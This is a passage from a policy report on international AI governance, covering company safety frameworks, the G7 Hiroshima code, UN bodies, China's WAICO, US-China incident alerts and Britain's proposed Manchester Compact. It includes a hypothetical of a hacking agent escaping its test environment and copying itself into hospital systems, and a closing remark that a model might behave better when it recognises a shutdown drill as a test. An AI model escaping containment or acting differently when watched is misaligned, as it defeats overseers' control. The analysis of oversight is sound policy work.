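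Stelling and colleagues, from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the quality of all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

Risk thresholds were among the weakest areas. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

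These percentages call for some caution because one of the study's authors also led work on the standard it used, and a young industry will naturally compare poorly with aviation. The study scored what companies had written, so a careful developer with a vague framework would do badly. However, a company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be blamed on an impossible standard, because at least one competitor had already made many of the missing commitments.

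There is less evidence on whether companies do what they have written. The *International AI Safety Report* update cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept them unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights. The result on weights is worrying because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

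### Changes to the frameworks

The best-known retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems. A developer that stops alone bears the whole burden, while less careful rivals continue and the public may be hardly any safer.

METR had helped Anthropic develop the original policy, and its policy director criticized the change, calling it further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. The director feared that without binary thresholds, danger could rise so gradually that no single step would cause alarm.

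Anthropic's revision seems to conflict with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold. It may not break the commitments, though, because they allow companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as companies explain the changes publicly. This clause is sensible for testing methods, which improve every few months. But if it also covers the promise not to develop a model, any company could withdraw from the strictest commitment by announcing its withdrawal.

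METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of the policy after the February 2026 rewrite, two of them in April. Anyone checking whether a release complied would have to know which version applied when it came out.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, which must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Some revisions have made companies' frameworks stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

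Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies' commitments had become weaker or less specific. They don't treat every change as a retreat, since developers learn from experience. But they criticize companies for often failing to document what they changed and why, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company was fixing a flaw in a commitment or backing away from it.

### Whether voluntary commitments lead to law or replace it

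The strongest evidence that voluntary commitments help lead to laws comes from the EU, California and New York. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher who helped popularise "if-then" commitments, argued that companies could try out rules that governments might later adopt. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if a model acquires a particular capability. Once one company follows such a rule, others find it harder to claim that it is impractical.

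Lawmakers have since built on companies' safety frameworks. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Those that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

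These laws make it much riskier for a company to ignore its promises, but they leave it a good deal of freedom over what to promise. In California, a developer describes its own thresholds and safeguards, so a vague framework may be legally safer than a precise one. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework. A developer can also avoid breaking a promise to pause by removing it from its framework.

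The argument against voluntary commitments is that they let governments appear to act while putting off legislation. After Seoul, Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory rules, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". At Bletchley, several participants had expected voluntary promises to become legally binding. Just over two years later in New Delhi, governments endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" and did not mention making them binding.

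It is hard to prove that the commitments caused this, because many governments might have avoided binding rules anyway. The American government's opposition to global oversight would be enough to explain much of it. But the summits fit the second case better than the first. States planned to identify thresholds alongside companies, but only the companies wrote theirs, and the states' part disappeared from the agenda. The commitments have led to some domestic law but, so far, no international duty.

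Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control over AI, still hoped in New Delhi that the companies' promises would begin "a process leading to binding international agreements". A more modest step would be to make existing promises easier to check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a report from a China-based international organisation, calls for countries to coordinate verification so that people can compare safety commitments and track them over time. The report's listed contributors include staff of MiniMax, one of the Seoul signatories that METR lists as having published no framework.

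## The G7 code of conduct for AI developers

The G7 governments wrote a code of conduct for AI developers seven months before companies made their promises in Seoul. The G7 is a group of rich democracies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) whose meetings the EU also attends. The code is voluntary and sets almost no expectations for states. Unlike most voluntary AI texts, it has a permanent monitoring system. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish their answers to a common questionnaire, which the OECD runs.

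### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the G7 was responding to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders welcomed two documents (G7, 2023). The International Guiding Principles are eleven short statements about developing AI safely. The International Code of Conduct sets out the same points in more detail, as eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. In December, ministers extended the principles to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI.

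The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists actions for developers to take "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. It restates countries' existing human rights duties and lets each country apply the actions in its own way. The governments' main new promise was to propose ways of monitoring the code, which they did about fifteen months later.

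### The eleven actions

Under the code's most detailed action, developers should test their systems at several points, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The code lists seven kinds of risk to consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. This list is much closer to current worries about frontier AI than the Framework Convention is.

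Under the code, developers should watch for misuse and incidents after release, keep records of them, and share what they learn with other developers, governments and the public "as appropriate". They could also pay outsiders who find flaws. But the code sets no deadline for reporting an incident and names no authority to receive the report.

Developers should publish a report on every significant new release, covering the system's limitations, the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. They should also publish their risk-management policies.

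Under the code's action on security, developers should keep model weights in a secure environment, limit who can use them, and have a programme for detecting insiders who might steal them. For content provenance (evidence of where a picture or text came from), they should use watermarks or similar techniques where technically feasible. The provenance data should identify the model or service that made the content but need not identify the user.

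The remaining actions cover research on safety, AI projects to address problems such as climate change and disease, international technical standards, and the protection of personal data and copyright. Their wording is often weaker. For example, companies "are encouraged" to contribute to standards and to respect copyright, although they should also comply with the law.

### What "risk-based" means in the code

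Under the code, developers should follow the actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". The code has no risk categories like those in the AI Act and no thresholds, so each company judges how dangerous its systems are and how much testing is enough. A start-up that adapts a model to sort invoices can do much less than a company training one of the world's largest models, but the code does not specify how much less.

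One sentence in the code resembles a prohibition: organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems that, for instance, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This limit is broad on paper, but the code does not define "substantial", so a company that trusts its own safeguards can always conclude that the remaining risk is small enough.

### How companies shaped the code and the questionnaire

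The clearest link between companies and the code's content is a set of commitments that the American developer Inflection AI and six other companies made at the White House in July 2023. Inflection's statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* described the code as building on those commitments. Like the code, they covered outside testing, protection of model weights and watermarking, so leading developers had accepted much of the code before the G7 published it. This does not establish who proposed any particular line, or whether companies or the American government had more influence over the White House commitments.

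The consultation on the questionnaire is better documented. In March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring the code and asked the OECD to work out how. A task force of 17 organisations advised on the questionnaire's design, and the OECD (2025) acknowledged that some of the largest AI developers contributed.

Twenty organisations from ten countries then tested a draft between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). They included developers, universities and firms that sell AI audits. After the pilot, the OECD planned to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, streamline the text, build an adaptable online form and create a brand for participants. These changes would make reporting easier or more rewarding, but none involved checking the answers.

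After the first round, some companies complained that they were unsure whether to describe the whole company or a single system, and whether to answer as a developer or as a business using someone else's model. The OECD (2026) launched a larger revision, version 2.0, in May 2026 after another pilot with organisations from seven countries. It directs model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) to the questions most relevant to them. It also includes questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

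### Who has reported

The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections covered how organisations identify risks; manage those risks and protect information; report on their systems; govern themselves and handle incidents; label AI-generated content; fund safety research; and use AI for the public good.

Thirteen companies pledged to take part when the OECD opened the scheme in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. All thirteen reported that year, although Amazon's report appeared on 31 October, more than six months after the first deadline. Organisations filed 25 reports in total that year, including one from a South Korean school.

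By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports for the second round, including ones from Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had produced none the year before. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) examines the 31 reports submitted between June and September. Reports submitted by 15 January 2027 can still be included in a fuller analysis.

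More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, but fewer than half had published a report by the end of November. Mistral AI was among those that had not. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again. The OECD's list does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese company in either year. Bogen and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force had submitted a report in the first round.

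No binding law backs the code or the questionnaire, so a company that does not report faces no penalty (Inside Global Tech, *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices*, 2025). A vague report has no formal consequences either. The OECD does not review or verify reports before publishing them, so careless and careful participants can get the same listing. It warns that the listing does not endorse a company's practices or certify compliance with the code.

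Customers or journalists could still criticise a poor report, but only if they know it exists. About half of the 110 people who answered a survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of the scheme but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn and professional mailing lists, so awareness among the wider public is probably much lower.

### What the analyses found

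The first reports varied widely. The shortest had nine pages and Microsoft's had 60. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues examined, 13 described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models, and 10 did both. A customer could therefore struggle to compare two suppliers. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributed some of the variation to the unstructured form.

Most answers were also too general to verify. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The researchers attributed this partly to the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how.

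Some of the developers best able to give detailed answers did not do so. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) directs readers to a section of the company's website in nearly every answer. Those pages may be detailed, but the company can change them at any time, so the report is a poor record of what Anthropic was doing in April 2025.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one of the researchers later joined Amazon's cloud business. The study still criticizes large developers, which suggests that these ties did not soften it much.

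The paper also describes some benefits. Filling in the questionnaire can help a company find gaps in its policies and decide who is responsible for what. Smaller firms can learn from how others organise their safety work.

Version 2.0 combines tick-box answers with written explanations, which makes it easier to count practices. Of the 31 organisations in the latest analysis, 26 build or deploy AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reports that 20 of the 26 have specific practices for identifying agent risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. Such access matters because a model that can reach a company's payments can do damage it could not do in a chat window. These figures are based on what organisations reported and don't measure how well they control their agents.

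European law may improve the reports indirectly, because a company that has already gathered evidence for the EU can reuse some of it in a public report. CeSIA, a French research centre, compared the new questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), 80% of the questions touch on subjects that the EU rules cover, and 58% of those, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partially with the rules.

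### What an outsider can learn from OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the more informative examples. It runs to 30 pages and answers many of the questions directly. Even so, its answers on identifying risk leave a reader with a good deal to look up:

| Subject of the question | OpenAI's answer | What a reader must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
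| Classes of risk | Models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" ones before further development | Which test results put a model in each class |
| Testing before release | More than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages, tested GPT-4o | What they found and what OpenAI changed |
| Use of incident reports | "Yes" | How many incidents there were and how serious |
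| Measures of risk | Examples include how often the company's systems flag outputs | The actual figures |
| Outside assessors | The American and British AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo | How much time and access they had |

The answer about outside assessors is probably the most useful for checking OpenAI's account, because readers can compare it with what the assessors have published. The report also links to OpenAI's system cards, its documents about individual models, which contain some of the missing test results. A researcher could use the report to find this evidence, but would learn little from the report itself about how well the safeguards work.

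The answer on classes of risk also omits the exception for competitors' releases that OpenAI added to its safety framework in April 2025, the month of the report. Someone who read only that answer would think the framework's requirements were firmer than they were. The OECD did not check the answer against the framework, and the questionnaire had no specific question about when a company may relax its own rules.

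OpenAI published a second report in October 2026. Comparing a company's reports from different years could show when it drops a safeguard or stops using an outside tester. This is harder for the first two rounds because the questionnaire changed between them, so a practice may disappear from a report only because the question about it changed.

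## The United Nations bodies and the Shanghai treaty organisation

Most countries had no part in writing the G7 code. In September 2024 a group of experts advising the UN secretary-general counted 118 countries, mostly developing ones, that had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven included the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's treaty talks. Two projects are now open to these countries. The UN has created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue for all its members, and China is leading an effort to create a treaty organisation based in Shanghai. Both projects set up institutions before their members have agreed on any rules.

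### Two resolutions and a compact

The UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. Most of the text encourages states to make AI safe and to share its benefits. In its strongest passage, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The Assembly did not define "undue" or name any systems to which this applied.

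China led a second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with the United States among the co-sponsors. It concerns capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills, computers or data to develop and use AI. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which matters to China because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Both resolutions leave out military AI.

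In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad text on digital technology attached to the larger Pact for the Future. In the Compact they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on governing it. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last minute to stress that the UN should not intervene in countries' domestic affairs, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment. Russia has since signed the Shanghai agreement, although one of the Shanghai organisation's stated priorities is to help implement the Compact.

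None of these texts obliges a state to do anything. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can make recommendations to states, but it can bind them only on the UN's own affairs, such as its budget. A government that kept using a system that posed undue risks would be ignoring a recommendation. It might also be breaking the law, but only under human rights treaties it had already joined.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

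In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general selects candidates from an open call and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.

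The Panel's main task is to write a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The Assembly wanted this summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could therefore report strong evidence that some models help people make biological weapons, but recommending a ban on those models would probably exceed its mandate.

The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach and objected to the UN dictating how countries govern AI. This is a weak objection to the Panel's formal powers, because the Panel cannot require countries to do anything.

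The objection to the body makes more sense as a worry that a treaty could follow. Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. The panel published its first assessment in 1990, and states concluded the UN climate convention in 1992. A government that doesn't want a global AI treaty has some reason to oppose a body whose findings could help others argue for one. But the climate precedent is far from a guarantee, and AI capabilities may change considerably in the time it takes to write one assessment.

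The Dialogue is a forum where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can compare their approaches. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the UN's AI for Good summit, and another for 2027 in New York. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. States do not have to attend, follow the summary or act on the Panel's findings. They can next revisit their broader promises when the Assembly reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

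### The agreement signed in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony.

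The first signatories included Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Dominica signed on 30 July. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the number of signatories to 37. In November the Chinese foreign ministry said there were 38 founding members, but did not name the newest.

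China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get the organisation running, according to 曹 and 孙's Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

The Chinese government calls all signatories founding members, but China's own ratification suggests that signing alone does not bind a country. The figure of 38 is therefore better evidence of political support than of legal commitment.

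SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards, gives the fullest description of WAICO's structure in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It reports that a Council will make the decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state can apply to join.

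According to a summary by China's state news agency Xinhua, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), the agreement covers decision-making procedures and membership, among other subjects. But neither this summary nor SESEC's explains how the Council votes, who pays for the organisation, or how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force.

China's influence over the Council will depend heavily on the voting rule. If the Council decides by consensus, any member can block a proposal, including one China wants. If it decides by simple majority, smaller countries could outvote China. If votes depend on financial contributions, China could control the outcome, since it has by far the largest economy of any member.

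### What the organisation aims to do and what members owe

WAICO has three priorities, according to Xinhua. It will help countries build their capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation, so that developing countries share in the benefits of AI. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encourage open-source development. Finally, it will support the UN, including by helping to implement the Global Digital Compact.

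RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement by a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds that WAICO is supposed to harmonise standards and make different countries' AI systems work together. Its aims also include promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI.

These are tasks for the organisation, and they give little indication of what a member must do at home. Xinhua says joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others, which is reassuring to governments that dislike regulation. That wording leaves room for some constraints, but neither Chinese summary mentions a use of AI that members must ban, a test they must require or a risk threshold they must respect. Members' duties probably concern the running of the organisation, such as taking part in the Council.

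A binding treaty can therefore set less demanding standards for governments than a non-binding resolution does. If a WAICO member's police used a facial recognition system that often led to wrongful arrests, critics could cite the General Assembly's first 2024 resolution. The published descriptions of the Shanghai agreement contain nothing as specific.

WAICO could still produce rules later. When China first proposed it, Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. The three priorities that Xinhua listed a year later do not include guidelines, although one includes building "policy consensus". Rules may be more likely to come through standards. These are usually voluntary, but if several members' ministries bought only software that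 met a WAICO standard, suppliers would have to follow it to win those contracts.

Capacity-building can also improve safety, depending on what people learn. The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It found that most had relatively strong institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If this pattern holds more widely, many countries need people who can test models more than they need new institutions. WAICO could train such people, but it could equally spend its budget on helping ministries adopt chatbots.

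### How companies take part

Companies have no vote in the UN's work, but they can endorse the Global Digital Compact and take part in the Dialogue. Their employees can also sit on the Scientific Panel, because the Assembly excluded only UN staff. The limit of two members per affiliation prevents any one company from filling the Panel, but it would not stop ten companies from placing one employee each.

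Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but does not by itself remove the conflict. Suppose a member holds shares in a company that sells AI agents, and the Panel is deciding how strongly to word a finding about the dangers of agents. If the member declared the shares, colleagues would know to be careful, but the member could still soften the wording unless a rule made them withdraw from the discussion. The Panel has good reason to want some members from industry, because companies hold much of the evidence about how the newest models behave.

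According to SESEC, WAICO's provision on observers covers states and intergovernmental organisations; SESEC does not mention companies. Companies may still have a large practical role as suppliers. If a health ministry in Zambia wanted software to read X-rays, WAICO's matching service could introduce the ministry to a Chinese supplier. The supplier would gain a customer, and perhaps an interest in how WAICO writes its standards for medical AI.

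The annual Shanghai conference gives companies another way to reach officials. The 2026 conference, which opened the day after the signing, drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, as well as guests from industry and academia. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) lists the WAICO agreement as a major outcome, alongside the event's results for industry. Companies therefore had access to the governments involved, but this is not evidence that they influenced the agreement. Official accounts of the signing mention only governments and international organisations.

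### What China, the United States and developing countries want

China presents WAICO as a response to developing countries' fear that AI will leave them behind. In June 2026 its government described the organisation as a way to practise multilateralism and bridge the "digital and intelligent divide", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). A year earlier, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called AI an international public good. China has also supported the UN's work on AI by co-sponsoring the American resolution and leading its own.

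China has commercial and political interests too. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China has financed infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will get real influence or just adopt Chinese-led standards. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and buys Chinese cloud services may find it expensive to switch. The same is true of a country that depends on American suppliers, so governments have reason to negotiate carefully with both.

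The Trump administration has a reasonable case for opposing global governance of AI. The UN gives an equal vote to governments that use AI for censorship, and a slow global process could produce rules that careful countries follow and others ignore. But if the United States refuses to take part, American officials will have less say over the evidence and standards that other countries use, and China will have more.

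The UN gives developing countries an equal vote on a body's mandate and membership, but its Panel and Dialogue will not supply computers or train engineers on a large scale. WAICO, which a single powerful country initiated and hosts, promises more practical help. Most governments don't have to choose between the two. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and signed the Shanghai agreement in 2026.

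Developing countries do not act as a bloc. India and Nigeria are not among the 37 signatories that SESEC names. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that those 37 have nearly half the world's population, but about 1.4 billion of those people live in China. The list also includes no EU country and leaves out Britain, Japan and the United States.

### Georgia's two signatures

Georgia signed the Framework Convention on the day it opened, and the Shanghai agreement almost two years later. Its government evidently saw no conflict between a human rights treaty and membership of WAICO, which China leads. WAICO lets its members cooperate with third parties, and the published summaries include no duty that would require Georgia to breach the Framework Convention.

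Georgia has not tested this, however, because the Framework Convention is not yet in force and China and its partners are still setting up WAICO. A conflict could arise later over a particular standard. For example, WAICO might recommend a design for public benefits software that keeps no record of how the system reaches its decisions. If the Framework Convention bound Georgia by then, Georgia would have to add the documentation that people need to challenge a decision before it could adopt the design. It could do this without breaking either treaty as long as WAICO's standards remained voluntary.

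## US-China talks and Britain's proposed G20 compact on human control of AI

The United States and China are home to most developers of frontier AI, but neither the Framework Convention nor the Shanghai agreement is likely to bind both countries. Their presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. They agreed to hold talks and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but accepted no legal limit on what their companies may build. When Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, it wants the group of major economies, which includes both countries, to make wider commitments.

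### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

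*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on AI chips. This kept a narrow safety measure separate from one of the hardest disputes between the two countries.

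Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The next exchange was due by November.

China's public position was more general. A foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). He did not mention the incident channel, so it is less clear what China thinks it has agreed to.

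The American government has explicitly rejected global oversight of AI. After the Washington summit, Michael Kratsios repeated the objection he had made in New Delhi, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quoted Trump telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Xi's call does not commit China to any particular test or limit, although it sounds stricter than Trump's position.

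BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, claiming that the leaders had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. This is weak evidence of a new commitment, since it comes from a news aggregator and fits poorly with Trump's remarks that day.

The dialogue could still be useful. Before the meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing unreleased advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country could learn from the other's tests without revealing how its models work. But competition limits how much they will share. The United States tightened chip export restrictions just before Shenzhen, and analysts said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new curbs would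 test the improved relations.

### How incident notification would work

The announcement left most practical questions open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also don't explain who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

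Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that link, originally a pair of teleprinter lines, in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Each government had to maintain its end and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but the agreement did not list any events that either side had to report.

A second US-Soviet agreement, signed in 1971, added a requirement that each side immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. The US-China channel currently looks more like the 1963 link than the 1971 agreement, because the two countries have a means of communicating but no published rule about when to use it.

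Nuclear weapons also belonged to governments, which could expect their own armed forces to tell them about an accident. Companies run most frontier models, so a government may be among the last to know. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent gets out of its test environment and into the computers of a Chinese hospital group. A useful warning would require several steps:

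1. The company notices what has happened and works out which systems the agent has reached.
2. It tells the American government, which is much more likely if the law requires it to.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and which details they can safely share.
4. A Chinese duty officer receives the message, checks that it is genuine and warns the hospitals.
5. The two sides exchange updates until someone has stopped the agent.

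Each step takes time. Britain's planned cyber security law would give operators of essential services 24 hours to report a serious attack. If the American company had the same deadline and officials needed another 12 hours to warn China, the warning might arrive 36 hours after the company discovered the problem. An agent that copies itself could reach many machines by then.

Each state would therefore need a domestic reporting law, an office open day and night, and a definition of "incident" shared with the other state. It would also need to decide which department is in charge. Bessent led the talks on the AI channel, but the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials would need to know in advance which channel to use if AI agents disrupted a military network.

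A government also has reasons to keep quiet. Sending a warning means admitting that one of its companies lost control of a model, and it may reveal a software flaw that the other side could exploit. The main reason to send it anyway is that if Chinese officials traced the intrusion to American computers before they heard from Washington, they might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

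Neither side could easily check whether the other had reported everything. A state can discover an attack on its own hospitals and demand an explanation, but it would probably never hear of an agent that misbehaved only on its developer's computers. Notification therefore works better for incidents that cross borders than for early signs of danger inside a company.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. American critics of regulation, by contrast, often complain that domestic rules would help China. If Singer is right, a reporting law for American developers could make the channel more valuable to both governments.

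### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, said in September that the country's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a worldwide agreement.

On 30 November Burnham named the proposal the Manchester Compact and gave it a more urgent purpose. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might be unable to understand or control. Britain's AI Security Institute had written that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for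 global action* (2026). The institute also said it was highly uncertain whether AI's capabilities would outpace people's ability to oversee it.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact, but Britain has not published a draft text. The compact would probably not be a treaty, because G20 leaders usually issue political declarations. The guardrails are much too broad to serve as rules, and each would require governments to do quite different things.

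AI should be under human control, meaning that it does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A government could require developers to monitor the AI agents they use internally, keep a tested way of stopping them, and have a named person approve each major step in building a new model. Inspectors could read the logs and hold unannounced drills in which staff must shut down a group of agents.

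Governments could honestly promise specific precautions, but they could not certify that a model will always do what people want. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the institute's leaders told Burnham nobody has a method for ensuring this. A model might also behave better during a drill if it recognised that it was being tested.

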